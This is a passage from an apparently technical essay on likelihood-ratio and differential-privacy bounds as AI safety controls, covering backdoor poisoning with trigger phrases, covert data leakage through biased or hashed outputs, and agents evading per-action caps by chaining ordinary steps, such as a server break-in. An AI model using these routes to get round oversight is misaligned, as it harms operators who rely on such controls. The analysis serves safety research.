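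Such an attack is realistic. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

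None of these models had DP training, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack would work against DP-SGD. Clipping and noise might well stop it, or force the attacker to plant more documents. But a guarantee that 250 documents raise a probability at most tenfold requires ε ≤ (ln 10)/250 ≈ 0.009 per document. Larger datasets make a small ε easier to reach, because each record enters a smaller share of the batches. This helps a defender because the number of documents to guard against stays about the same as the dataset grows.

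Better accounting extends the guarantee to somewhat larger groups. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that applying the trade-off curve once per record gives a group bound that in general cannot be improved. For the Gaussian curve above, this multiplies μ by m for a group of m records. Eleven records can raise the probability from 10⁻⁹ to at most 0.9%. The bound reaches one half at about 18 records and is indistinguishable from 1 at 250.

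### Sequences, documents and people

A value of ε means little until the developer states what counts as a record. In VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Long documents span several sequences, and short ones share a sequence. The training mixture can include the same document up to seven times, though usually fewer than three. The guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate record. The table shows how the limits follow from group privacy, ignoring δ.

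| What changes | Sequences affected | Limit on the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One sequence | 1 | 7.4 |
| One document of 5,000 tokens | up to 6 | 160,000 |
| The same document, included seven times | up to 42 | 3 × 10³⁶ |
| 100 short posts by one person, each in its own sequence | 100 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. A document of that length would span at least two VaultGemma sequences, so the limit for 250 of them would be at least e¹⁰⁰⁰.

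These are worst cases, and the measured influence of repeated text was much smaller. Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and compared its continuations with the next 50 tokens of each sample. They found no exact or near copies, while every earlier Gemma model without DP had produced some.

A developer can instead define a record as a whole document, or as everything one person wrote, and clip the combined gradient of each record. This gives people the protection they would probably expect, but larger records mean fewer of them, so each one needs relatively more noise to hide it. Defining records by person also requires knowing who wrote what, and it helps against poisoning only if the attacker can't contribute under many identities.

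### The clean-room theorem

In copyright, DP can support a guarantee for the user of a model. Cohen takes the idea from clean-room design, in which engineers build a product from a description without ever seeing the competitor's version. His theorem has three premises:

- The developer trains the model with (ε, δ)-DP, where each item in the dataset is one record.
- The dataset is golden, so at most one item derives from any given copyrighted work.
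- The user is careful. Take any work c, and suppose that she used a model trained without the item that derives from c. The probability that her result is substantially similar to c, or to any protected work from which no training item derives, is at most β.

Let N be the number of copyrighted works from which some training item derives. The theorem then limits the probability κ that the user copies any copyrighted work with the real model:

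κ ≤ (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

For each work c, the proof compares the real model with a reference model trained without anything derived from c. Because the dataset is golden, this removes at most one record, so the DP guarantee applies. Anything the user does with the model, including sending many prompts and editing the results, counts as post-processing, so her probability of copying c with the real model is at most e^ε · β + δ. Summing this over the N works gives most of the bound, and the works with no derivative in the data add one more β. The bound applies to a probability averaged over both training runs and the user's choices.

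Cohen illustrates the theorem with ε = 5 and N = 200,000. A bestselling novelist may accept a copying risk of 10⁻⁹, while someone writing a wedding toast may accept 10%. He gives the required β as about 10⁻¹⁵ for the novelist and 10⁻⁶ for the toast. These figures appear to omit the factor e⁵ ≈ 148. With δ = 0, the theorem requires β ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the novelist and 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the toast.

The correction matters because Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The β required for the toast had seemed easy to achieve, but it is now near the strict end of that range, and the β required for the novelist is even further out of reach. A positive δ increases the novelist's risk further. With VaultGemma's δ, the term N · δ alone would be 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 22,000 times the risk she accepts. The theorem is more useful for smaller datasets. With N = 20,000,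 ε = 2 and an accepted risk of 1%, the required β is about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

Cohen considers the factor N far too pessimistic, since a photorealistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. Counting only the works that share ideas with what the user is making should reduce N greatly. The premise about the user is harder to fix, because nobody, not even the user, can check it. Cohen's main defense is that people constantly see copyrighted work and still create original work.

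### Protecting outputs instead of weights

DP-SGD protects the weights, so its guarantee holds even against someone who has a copy of the model. A company that lets users see only outputs can use a weaker form of protection, private prediction, which Dwork and Feldman formalised in 2018. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, apply it to text with a method called PMixED:

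1. Split the private data into N disjoint shards and fine-tune a copy of a public model on each.
2. For each new token, select some of the fine-tuned models at random.
3. Mix each selected model's next-token distribution with the public model's. Give the fine-tuned model as much weight as possible while keeping the mixture within a fixed Rényi divergence of the public model, in both directions.
4. Average the mixtures and sample a token from the result.

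Sampling a token is already random, so the method adds no noise. It protects each record by combining the limit in step 3 with the average in step 4, since a record can affect only one of the N models. By a formula in *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), if each mixture may be up to 0.25 nats from the public model at order 2, removing a record could change the output distribution by up to 1 nat with a single fine-tuned model. With 100 models the limit is 0.017 nats, before counting the benefit of random selection.

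PMixED also keeps its next-token distribution close to the public model's, because averaging the mixtures cannot take it outside the limit in step 3. The public model is an existing reference that people can test, which DP-SGD doesn't provide. But the limit is on a Rényi divergence of finite order, so it is weaker for very rare tokens.

*Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that protecting outputs uses privacy budget for every token, while private training uses it only once. PMixED divides a fixed budget among a planned number of tokens. After that many tokens, the operator must stop answering or accept a weaker guarantee.

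Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) reduce this drawback in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* by using PAC privacy, which limits how much an observer can learn on average. They train 128 adapters, small sets of additional weights for a public model, on overlapping parts of the private data, with each record going to exactly half of the adapters. The system secretly chooses one adapter and uses it throughout. For each token, the public model proposes candidates and every adapter picks one. The system adds noise to the secret adapter's choice according to how much the adapters disagree, and outputs the winning token. If all the adapters pick the same token, it reveals nothing about which adapter is in use and needs no noise.

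The guarantee limits the mutual information between the outputs and the identity of the secret adapter. At the strictest setting tested, the limit is 2⁻³² nats per token, or about 0.00023 nats after a million tokens. After that many tokens, an observer guessing whether the secret adapter was trained on a given record is right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because mutual information is an average log likelihood ratio, the guarantee doesn't cap the probability of a rare output.

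Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also tested the system with a planted string they had forced adapters to memorise. At one setting, observers could not tell whether the secret adapter had trained on the string, but the system produced it about equally often whether or not the adapter had. This is probably because the noise depends on the outputs of all 128 adapters, including those that memorised the string. PAC privacy compares secret adapters within a system already trained on the record, whereas DP compares the system with one never trained on it, which would almost never produce a random string by chance.

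## Do the bounds hold over long outputs and many queries?

Language models write one token at a time and agents take one action after another, so many practical methods limit the likelihood ratio at each step. Over a long output, these limits multiply. Suppose that, whatever text came before, the model gives each possible next token at most 2^k times the reference's probability. The likelihood ratio of a text y with T tokens is the product of the ratios of its tokens, so

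P(y)/Q(y) ≤ 2^k · 2^k · … · 2^k = 2^(kT).

A limit of k bits at each of T steps allows up to kT bits over the whole text. If the limit varies from step to step, the total limit is the sum of the step limits, as He and colleagues prove for the max-divergence version of Anchored Decoding.

### Long copies and short catastrophes

Vyas and colleagues combined two language models with 350 million parameters by taking the minimum of their probabilities for each token, and k averaged 0.228 bits per token. A bound of about 30 bits allows a catastrophe with a reference probability of 10⁻⁹ to become certain. At this rate, the bound reaches that size after about 131 tokens, or roughly a paragraph.

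The same budget still rules out verbatim copying of a long text. The reference's probability for a typical text falls by about 3.2 bits per token, while the budget grows by only 0.228 bits per token, so the limit on copying gets stricter as the text gets longer.

| Length in tokens | Total budget in bits | Limit on reproducing a given text of this length | Limit on a catastrophe with reference probability 10⁻⁹ |
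|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.4 | 2⁻¹⁵⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 22.8 | 2⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.7% |
| 131 | 29.9 | 2⁻³⁹³ | 98% |
| 500 | 114 | 2⁻¹⁴⁹⁹ | none |

A bound that protects more than adequately against copying can thus guarantee nothing useful about a short catastrophic action. A command that wipes a disk may take only ten tokens, but the budget depends on the length of the whole output, including the hundreds of tokens that lead up to the command.

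The last column is a worst case, but a model can reach it without doing anything conspicuous at any single step. A limit of 0.228 bits per token lets each token become up to 1.17 times as likely as it is under the reference. Suppose a catastrophe requires 131 choices in a row to go a certain way, and the reference makes each of them that way 85.4% of the time. The reference would cause the catastrophe about once in a billion attempts, but a model within the limit could make every choice that way and cause it every time.

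These figures are illustrative, because 0.228 bits is an average over ordinary text, not a limit the method enforces. The units are also uncertain. Vyas and colleagues state all their logarithms are base 2, but a loss of 3.2 for a model of this size looks more like nats. If so, both per-token figures are 1.44 times as large in bits, and the limit on the catastrophe disappears after about 91 tokens.

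For very long outputs, Vyas and colleagues suggest measuring divergence over shorter stretches. It might be acceptable for ten pages to contain 100 words from a protected work if the words are spread out, but not if they all fall within one 200-word passage. This makes sense for copying, where the harm depends on how much copied text appears together, but it does not help when a single line is enough to cause harm.

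### One budget for the whole output

The simplest remedy is to apply the capped filter to the complete text. If the filter abstains after a rejection, a cap of 10 bits means that a catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference model has probability at most about 10⁻⁶ after filtering, whether the text has 20 tokens or 20,000. Consensus sampling also has a single bound for the whole response, whatever its length.

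Long texts rarely pass. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the output, because even differences in punctuation add up. They also say it may shrink more slowly, because a good model adapts to the text so far. Once the first half follows one convention, both models will probably continue it, even if one of them would seldom have started that way.

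The alternative is a running account, which enforces the same total while the model writes:

1. Start with a budget of K bits for the whole text.
2. Before each token, cap every candidate's likelihood ratio at 2^r, where r is the number of bits left.
3. Draw a token and subtract its log likelihood ratio from r.
4. If r reaches zero, draw the next token from the reference.

Step 4 follows from step 2. When r = 0, no token may be more likely than under the reference, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, they must be equal. Drawing from the reference uses none of the budget, so the text can be any length. If the model draws a token that is less likely than under the reference, the log ratio is negative and the budget grows. The total used never exceeds K, so every complete text, and therefore every event, is at most 2^K times as likely as under the reference.

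He and colleagues prove this guarantee for a more cautious way of tracking the budget, which counts the largest ratio any token could have had at each step. Their method also releases the budget gradually. In the KL version, they tested letting the strong model write freely until it had used the whole budget, then switching to the safe model. This gave a worse trade-off between copying and quality than gradual release, probably because copying tends to start early, when the strong model was still unrestricted.

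Such an account protects against rare catastrophes only if it tracks likelihood ratios rather than KL divergence, which rare tokens barely affect, and if its total stays fixed as outputs get longer. He et al. set their total to a per-token allowance times the maximum length, which suits the problem of copying but makes the total grow with length, as in the table. With a fixed K of 10 bits and an average use of 0.228 bits per token, the account would run out after about 44 tokens. The reference model would then write more than nine tenths of a 500-token answer.

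### A prompt that removes the protection

Even a bound on the whole output may fail if it varies from prompt to prompt. Cohen proves that CP-Δ, which rescales the minimum of two models trained on separate shards, can return a training work in full when the prompt contains only the work's unprotected ideas. His example is a request for rhyming advice about proceeding in life, facing fear and loneliness, and being in charge of one's actions. The combined model could answer it with the complete text of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

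The proof constructs a training method for which this happens. The method trains an ordinary language model and adds a lookup table that lists each training work under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the work, and otherwise the ordinary model answers. Suppose a work c is in the first shard, no other work shares its description, and a user enters this description.

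- The first model finds c in its table and gives it a probability of 1, which leaves nothing for any other text.
- The second model has no entry for the description. Its ordinary part gives every text a positive probability, say 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for c.
- The minimum is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ at c and zero everywhere else, so rescaling raises c to a probability of 1.

This is consistent with the theorem about CP-Δ. The overlap on this prompt is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so k is 1,000 bits, which exactly offsets the low probability under the reference. The guarantee holds but is useless here, and the user would not notice unless the operator reported k for each prompt. On such a prompt, CP-k with a hard threshold can instead redraw forever. A filter that abstains after a fixed number of draws avoids both problems.

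A model that has memorised its data heavily may act much like this lookup table, even though nobody would build one on purpose. Cohen discusses experiments in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked image generators protected by a variant of CP-k. When the prompt was the target image's original caption, 0.40% of single outputs infringed. Prompts optimised with access to the model raised this to 8.52%. The prompts were a few words long and contained nothing copyrightable. The variant accepted a fixed share of the outputs instead of fixing k, so the theorem about CP-k does not directly apply to it. Cohen still regards the results as strong evidence of a weakness in CP-k, but they do not show that a model with the same small k on every prompt would fail.

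### Leaking a dataset a little at a time

Cohen's second theorem shows that even a model with a fixed k on every prompt can reveal its entire training set over many queries, however small k is. The proof uses a very safe reference, which ignores the prompt and returns random bits.

Suppose first that k is 10. The reference returns ten random bits, so each possible answer has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. The other model treats the prompt as a position in its training data and returns the ten bits stored there with probability 1. That is 2¹⁰ times the probability under the reference, the most a 10-bit bound allows. A user can read a dataset of a million bits in 100,000 queries by asking for each ten-bit block in turn.

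If k is less than 1, the model answers with a single bit and leans slightly towards the correct one. With k = 0.1, it can return the stored bit with probability 2^0.1/2, or 53.6%, where the reference returns it half the time. The user repeats each question and takes the majority answer. For a dataset of a million bits, about 7,200 repetitions per bit recover everything with at least 99% probability. That takes about seven billion queries, so a small k offers real protection if queries are limited, but not otherwise. Cohen notes that the construction also works with more realistic references. A model could write ordinary text and hide the bias in the text's hash, a single bit computed from the text.

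The limits add across queries as they do across tokens, so N answers with a limit of k bits each have a combined limit of Nk bits. For example, under consensus sampling with five rounds, six responses give the unsafe models enough capacity to leak a four-digit PIN.

Separate harms build up more slowly. If the reference has a risk of at most 10⁻⁹ on every prompt, and each answer may have 10 bits of divergence, the expected number of catastrophes in a million answers is at most about one. This bound grows linearly with the number of answers, not exponentially. But it would still allow about one expected catastrophe a day for a service that answers a million prompts a day, so an operator must choose k based on the planned number of queries.

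Cohen calls a training method tainted if some fixed procedure, given no information about the dataset except the ideas of one work in it, almost always extracts a copy of protected training material from the model. Both of his constructions are tainted, although each satisfies a form of near access-freeness. He argues that any meaningful definition of copyright protection must exclude such methods.

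Differentially private training avoids this problem because querying the trained weights is post-processing, which leaves ε and δ unchanged regardless of the number of queries. In Cohen's second construction, however, the model reads its stored dataset at every query.

The risk of harm still grows with the number of queries, because each additional answer gives both the trained model and the reference another chance to cause harm. DP keeps the same bound, apart from δ, on the ratio between their probabilities of giving at least one harmful answer, however many answers they give.

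### Agents and whole histories

For an agent acting in an environment, the bound must cover the whole history of its actions and the environment's responses. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of each action and response. If the environment responds in the same way to both policies, its probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio, leaving the product of the action ratios. A cap on this product therefore limits how much more likely any event in the history can be under the trained policy than under the reference policy, including consequences that no single action brings about.

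A cap on each action is much weaker than a cap on the whole history. For example, the reference model for a server administration agent might sometimes create accounts, change firewall rules and delete logs for ordinary reasons, but almost never in the order that would open the network to an intruder. Suppose a break-in takes ten such actions, and the reference takes each one, given the previous ones, with probability 1/8. It then completes the series with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹. With a cap of 3 bits per action, the trained agent could complete the series every time. Applying the same cap to the whole history limits that probability to about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹.

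Caps on single actions also depend on how the reference behaves in situations where nobody has observed it. Suppose that in one task in a million the reference ends up controlling a system it was never meant to manage, and then causes a disaster half the time. Its overall risk is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per task, so a test with several thousand tasks would almost certainly find nothing wrong. With a cap of 3 bits per action, another policy could steer into this situation every time in as few as seven actions. It could then follow the reference exactly and cause a disaster in half of all tasks.

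A cap on the whole history prevents this because it covers the steps that lead to the unfamiliar state. With a total budget of 3 bits, the risk is at most eight times that of the reference, or 4 × 10⁻⁶. The capped policy can't reach any state that the reference can never reach. Switching to the reference when the budget runs out is not safe in itself, because the agent may by then be in a state the reference handles badly. The bound holds only because the budget has limited how often the agent can reach such states.

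Capping the divergence of each action would be enough if the reference were safe in every state. If the reference's chance of a fatal action never exceeded 10⁻⁹, an agent allowed 3 bits of divergence per action would have a total risk of at most 8 × 10⁻⁶ over 1,000 actions. But the reference must also be safe in states that only the new policy reaches, and running the reference, however often, provides no evidence about those states. If the reference is a trained model, its behaviour there is extrapolated from other situations.

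The total divergence allowed also depends on when a history ends. An agent that keeps files or notes can use one session to prepare the next, so budgets that reset each session add up just as budgets that reset each token do. A hundred sessions with 3 bits each allow 300 bits in total. To keep the total at 3 bits, the operator would have to apply a single budget across all the sessions, and the agent would have to act exactly like its reference once that budget was used up. Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend consensus sampling to such interactions.

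## What do the bounds cost in capability?

A small budget for a whole history keeps catastrophes rare, but it restricts useful behaviour in the same way, because the event bound holds for every set of outputs. Let S be the set of outputs that solve a task. If no output is more than M times as likely under the model P as under the reference Q, then

P(S) ≤ M · Q(S).

If the likelihood ratio is capped at M, the model can solve the task at most M times as often as the reference does. The cap applies equally to useful and harmful outputs, so it cannot limit catastrophes without also limiting rare successes.

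Suppose the reference causes a catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁹, and the developer can tolerate 10⁻⁶. The cap M on the probability ratio is then 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the reference solves a task once in 1,000 tries, the capped model may solve it every time. If the reference solves a task once in 10⁸ tries, the capped model solves it at most once in 10⁵.

In general, a tolerable risk r allows a cap of r/Q(B), where B is the set of catastrophic outputs. The ceiling is then

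P(S) ≤ r · Q(S)/Q(B).

For a given limit on catastrophe risk, the ceiling on the trained model's success rate is proportional to the ratio of the reference's success rate to its catastrophe rate. Making the reference ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe raises the ceiling tenfold, as does making it ten times more likely to succeed at the task.

A cap on the whole history limits how often a model can complete long tasks. If the reference gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 65-step task about once in 940 attempts, so a model capped at 1,000 times the reference's probability could complete it every time. The same model could complete a 100-step task at most 2.7% of the time, and a 200-step task less than one time in a million. A separate cap of about 1.11 on each step would let the model finish a task of any length, but it would also allow the long chains of individually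 ordinary actions that a cap on the whole history is meant to prevent.

Working in rounds, with each capped model as the reference for the next, doesn't get around this, because the caps multiply.

### The Sudoku example

In her post on Rényi divergence, jessicata describes a case where the bound blocks something harmless. A person and a machine can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but by different methods. The developer trains a reference to fill in grids as the person would, but the machine can't reproduce the person's method, so the reference usually fails to solve the puzzle. A second model then searches for high-scoring grids under a penalty that keeps its max-divergence from the reference small. Unless the penalty is very weak, this model will rarely solve the puzzle either, although the machine could easily do so without the penalty.

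For example, suppose the puzzle has 50 empty cells and the reference fills each one correctly with probability 0.7. The reference then completes the grid with probability 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, and under a cap of 1,000, the trained model completes it with probability at most 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

The correct grid is the same whoever finds it, so the answer itself is not suspicious. The model loses capability only because the reference imitates the person imperfectly. If a person who solves nine puzzles in ten could serve as the reference directly, even a cap of 1.2 would allow a perfect score. Relaxing the penalty to a Rényi divergence of finite order might let the model solve the puzzle, but jessicata notes that this would give little guarantee that it did so in a human way.

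Any weak reference has the same effect. On programming tests, for instance, Anchored Decoding scored about 27 times as high as its safe model. That score would have been impossible if the probability of each whole program had been capped at less than about 27 times its probability under the safe model.

### How pass@k measures the ceiling

The ceiling's practical effect depends on how far useful training moves a model from its starting point. Researchers have studied this for reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, which rewards a language model when a program confirms its final answer. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RL only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent, the base model should match the trained model's pass@k when k is large.

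Pass@k gives a good estimate of the highest success rate a cap allows, although these experiments did not study caps. If the base model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. With the base model as reference and a cap of k, the highest possible success rate on a single attempt is the smaller of 1 and kq. The pass@k probability never exceeds this maximum and is always at least 63% of it. A base model's pass@256 is therefore within a factor of 1.6 of the best single-attempt success rate possible under a cap of 256.

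### Evidence that the ceiling leaves room

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved nearly every problem that the RL model did.

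The same study compared six RL algorithms, and for each one the base model's pass@256 was more than 40 points above the RL model's pass@1. A cap of 256, or 8 bits, would therefore have allowed far better single attempts than any of the algorithms produced.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern on 120 AIME problems.

| | Base, pass@1 | RL, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | RL, pass@256 |
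|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.3% | 19.8% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.8% | 28.3% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

The smaller base model's pass@4 was 20.8%, so even a cap of 4 would have allowed the average score that RL achieved. The larger base model's pass@16 was 38.6%, well above the RL model's single-attempt score. These models mainly struggle to pick out the right answer, and a cap of a few hundred would not have lowered their scores.

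Released models show much the same pattern. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examined 20 of them, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and divided their gains over their base models into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight of its finished attempts. After subtracting the reverse cases, where the base model solved a problem that the RL model had not, the third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Many of these apparent discoveries were also luck. Of 121 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, the base model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts.

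*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Pass@k can overstate the base model's ability, because wrong reasoning sometimes produces the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if the reasoning is also correct, and on that measure RL helps at every k. This stricter definition lowers the reference model's success rate, and so lowers the ceiling that the bound places on the trained model's. Yue and colleagues had already checked for this problem by reading the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. Lucky guesses are probably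 more of a problem in competition mathematics, where Yue and colleagues could check only a handful of cases.

### Evidence that the ceiling binds

The clearest counterexample comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Their puzzles are based on a 2010 game about sorting robots but use an invented programming language, so that no model could have seen solutions in training. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, given 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after RL.

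Ordinary RL failed here because no attempt ever earned a reward. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 training steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly.

A cap would have prevented much of this gain. The base model had no successes in 12,800 attempts, so we can say with 95% confidence that its average success rate was below about 1 in 4,300. With a cap of 1,000, no model could have solved more than 23% of the puzzles on average. Solving all of them would have required a cap of at least 4,300, and possibly much higher, because the experiment gives only an upper limit on the base model's success rate.

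Other results support the same conclusion less strongly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) alternated RL with brief training on a teacher's worked solutions to only 20 problems per round, near or beyond the limit of what the model could solve. Over three rounds, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points relative to the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. But a problem counts as solved at k = 256 even if only one attempt in 256 succeeds, so a modest cap on divergence might still allow many of these gains.

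*KARL* (2026), a study of search agents, presents its results as evidence that RL goes beyond what the base model knows. It reports that after three rounds of training, the agent's score on a single attempt matched the base model's best of eight, and its best of two beat the base model's best of sixteen. This may be new capability in a practical sense, but a cap of 8 would have allowed the same single-attempt score. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a variant of RL solved three AIME problems that neither the base model nor a standard RL model solved, with solutions that were improbable under both models.

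Agents that act over many turns are more likely to reach the ceiling, because small improvements at each step add up. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew (*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*). With eight attempts, RL raised the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 33.5% to 46.0% on database queries and from 48.3% to 59.0% on programming.

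Yet the RL model's individual actions were no better on average. In identical situations in the programming task, it chose the better action only 46.8% of the time, but after mistakes this rose to 67.3%. The agents seem to have learned to keep long sequences of actions on track, and a cap on whole histories limits that kind of improvement most.

### How rare a solution can training find?

These results conflict less than they seem to, because RL can reinforce a solution only after something has led the model to it. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. If all of them fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried denser rewards, incentives for diversity and better ways of assigning credit on a task the base model never solved.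 None of these worked, but adding easier versions of the task to the training data did.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a behavior must succeed for RL to teach it. They trained small language models on a text game in which a key usually opens a chest. After the key fails twice, it is usually better to try a hammer, and they controlled how often the training games showed this switch. Whether RL taught the switch depended on the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won. When that number was about 35, RL had an even chance of teaching the switch.

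None of 90 runs learned the switch when it appeared in 1 in 232 relevant decisions or fewer. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four to eight times as much RL. Failure to discover something at one RL budget is therefore only weak evidence that a larger budget would also fail.

A standard run in this experiment made 102,400 attempts, so with small groups, RL had even odds of learning a solution if the base model succeeded in roughly one attempt in 3,000. If the same number of successes were enough in a run of 100 million attempts at suitable problems, RL could pick up solutions that the base model finds about once in three million tries. That is a long extrapolation from tiny models, and the threshold changes with the training recipe. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) also shows that if the base model is hardly better than random guessing on a problem, improving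 it may take exponentially many steps. Still, if training budgets keep growing, a fixed cap will probably rule out more of what RL can achieve.

RL's dependence on sampled successes isn't a cap either. In one run, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points for a chest-like obstacle, even though the model had never tried the alternative tool on it during RL. The model had learned a general habit from other obstacles, and a dangerous habit could presumably spread the same way.

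### Differences in wording use up the budget

Even if a cap allows a given success rate, an existing RL model with that success rate may exceed the cap. Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that an RL-trained agent and its base model assigned to whole successful trajectories on terminal tasks. The base model assigned the RL agent's individual actions nearly as much probability as its own. But over a whole trajectory, including the written reasoning, the natural log of the likelihood ratio reached about 228, which is a ratio of about 10⁹⁹. A filter with a cap of 1,000 would accept such a trajectory about once in 10⁹⁶ draws.

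Much of this difference may be unrelated to solving the task. The RL model that Zhang and colleagues studied nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model's openings varied. If the base model used that phrase once in 10,000 answers, the opening alone would use 13 bits, which is more than the whole budget in the running example.

Changing a small share of tokens can also produce most of RL's gain. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that RL often leaves the distribution almost unchanged at more than 80% of token positions, and in some cases at more than 98%. Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid that samples from the base model, except where the base and RL models' most probable tokens differ, in which case it uses the RL model's token. About 4% of the hybrid's tokens came from the RL model, and it recovered 90.5% of the RL model's gain.

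Even this hybrid far exceeds any useful cap. Its average answer had 6,217 tokens, about 250 of them borrowed. The base model ranked none of these borrowed tokens first, so it gave each a probability of at most one half, while the hybrid always chose it. An average answer was therefore at least 2²⁵⁰ times as likely under the hybrid as under the base model. In the successful answers the researchers examined, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of content words, such as paraphrases.

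Some of the wording does matter, since forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. Still, a filter placed on an RL model will reject nearly all of its outputs, even on tasks where the ceiling is high. Best-of-n avoids this by selecting among the reference's own answers without changing their wording, but it needs a scorer that can recognise good ones.

Capping the probability of the final answer alone would ignore differences in wording. But computing that probability means adding up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that leads to the answer, and the bound would not cover harm done by the reasoning or by actions along the way.

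### What private training costs

In differentially private (DP) training, the reference model is trained on the same data minus one record, so it is about as capable as the model itself. The bound therefore hardly affects skills learned from many records, but it does limit knowledge that appears in only one. For example, if models trained without a record answer a question correctly 1% of the time on average, then with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, adding the record can raise this to at most 7.4%.

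The larger loss of capability comes from the noise, which affects everything the model learns. For a model with d parameters, the noise that DP-SGD adds to the averaged gradient has a total length of about σC√d/B, where σ is the noise multiplier, C the clipping limit and B the batch size. The averaged gradient is never longer than C. Google's VaultGemma has a billion parameters and was trained with a σ of about 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 sequences, which gives a noise length of about 0.04C. With batches of 1,000 and the same σ, the noise would be about 19 times as long as the longest possible gradient. Private training therefore needs enormous batches, especially for larger models.

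McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out the best way to divide a computing budget between model size, batch size and training steps. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and at 18 levels of noise. Each person in the dataset contributed one sequence of text.

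- **Model size.** The best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy.
- **Training text.** For ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is usually 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter. The usual recommendation without privacy is 20.
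- **Compute.** Beyond a certain point, more computation brings almost no improvement unless the dataset or ε also grows. With 100 million people's data and ε = 1, that point comes at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters.
- **Data.** Training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

McKenna and colleagues found that well-chosen configurations used 5 to 100 times less computation than the baselines they compared. Their conclusions about large batches are partly predictions, because they trained with batches of only 1,024 examples and calculated the effect of larger ones by assuming that the loss depends mainly on the ratio of noise to batch size.

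VaultGemma put a refined version of these laws into practice, and its final loss was within 1% of the prediction. It made 100,000 updates, which comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. At ε ≤ 2 per sequence, *VaultGemma* reports these benchmark scores, in percent:

| | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | SIQA (social situations) | TriviaQA (factual recall) |
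|---|---|---|---|---|
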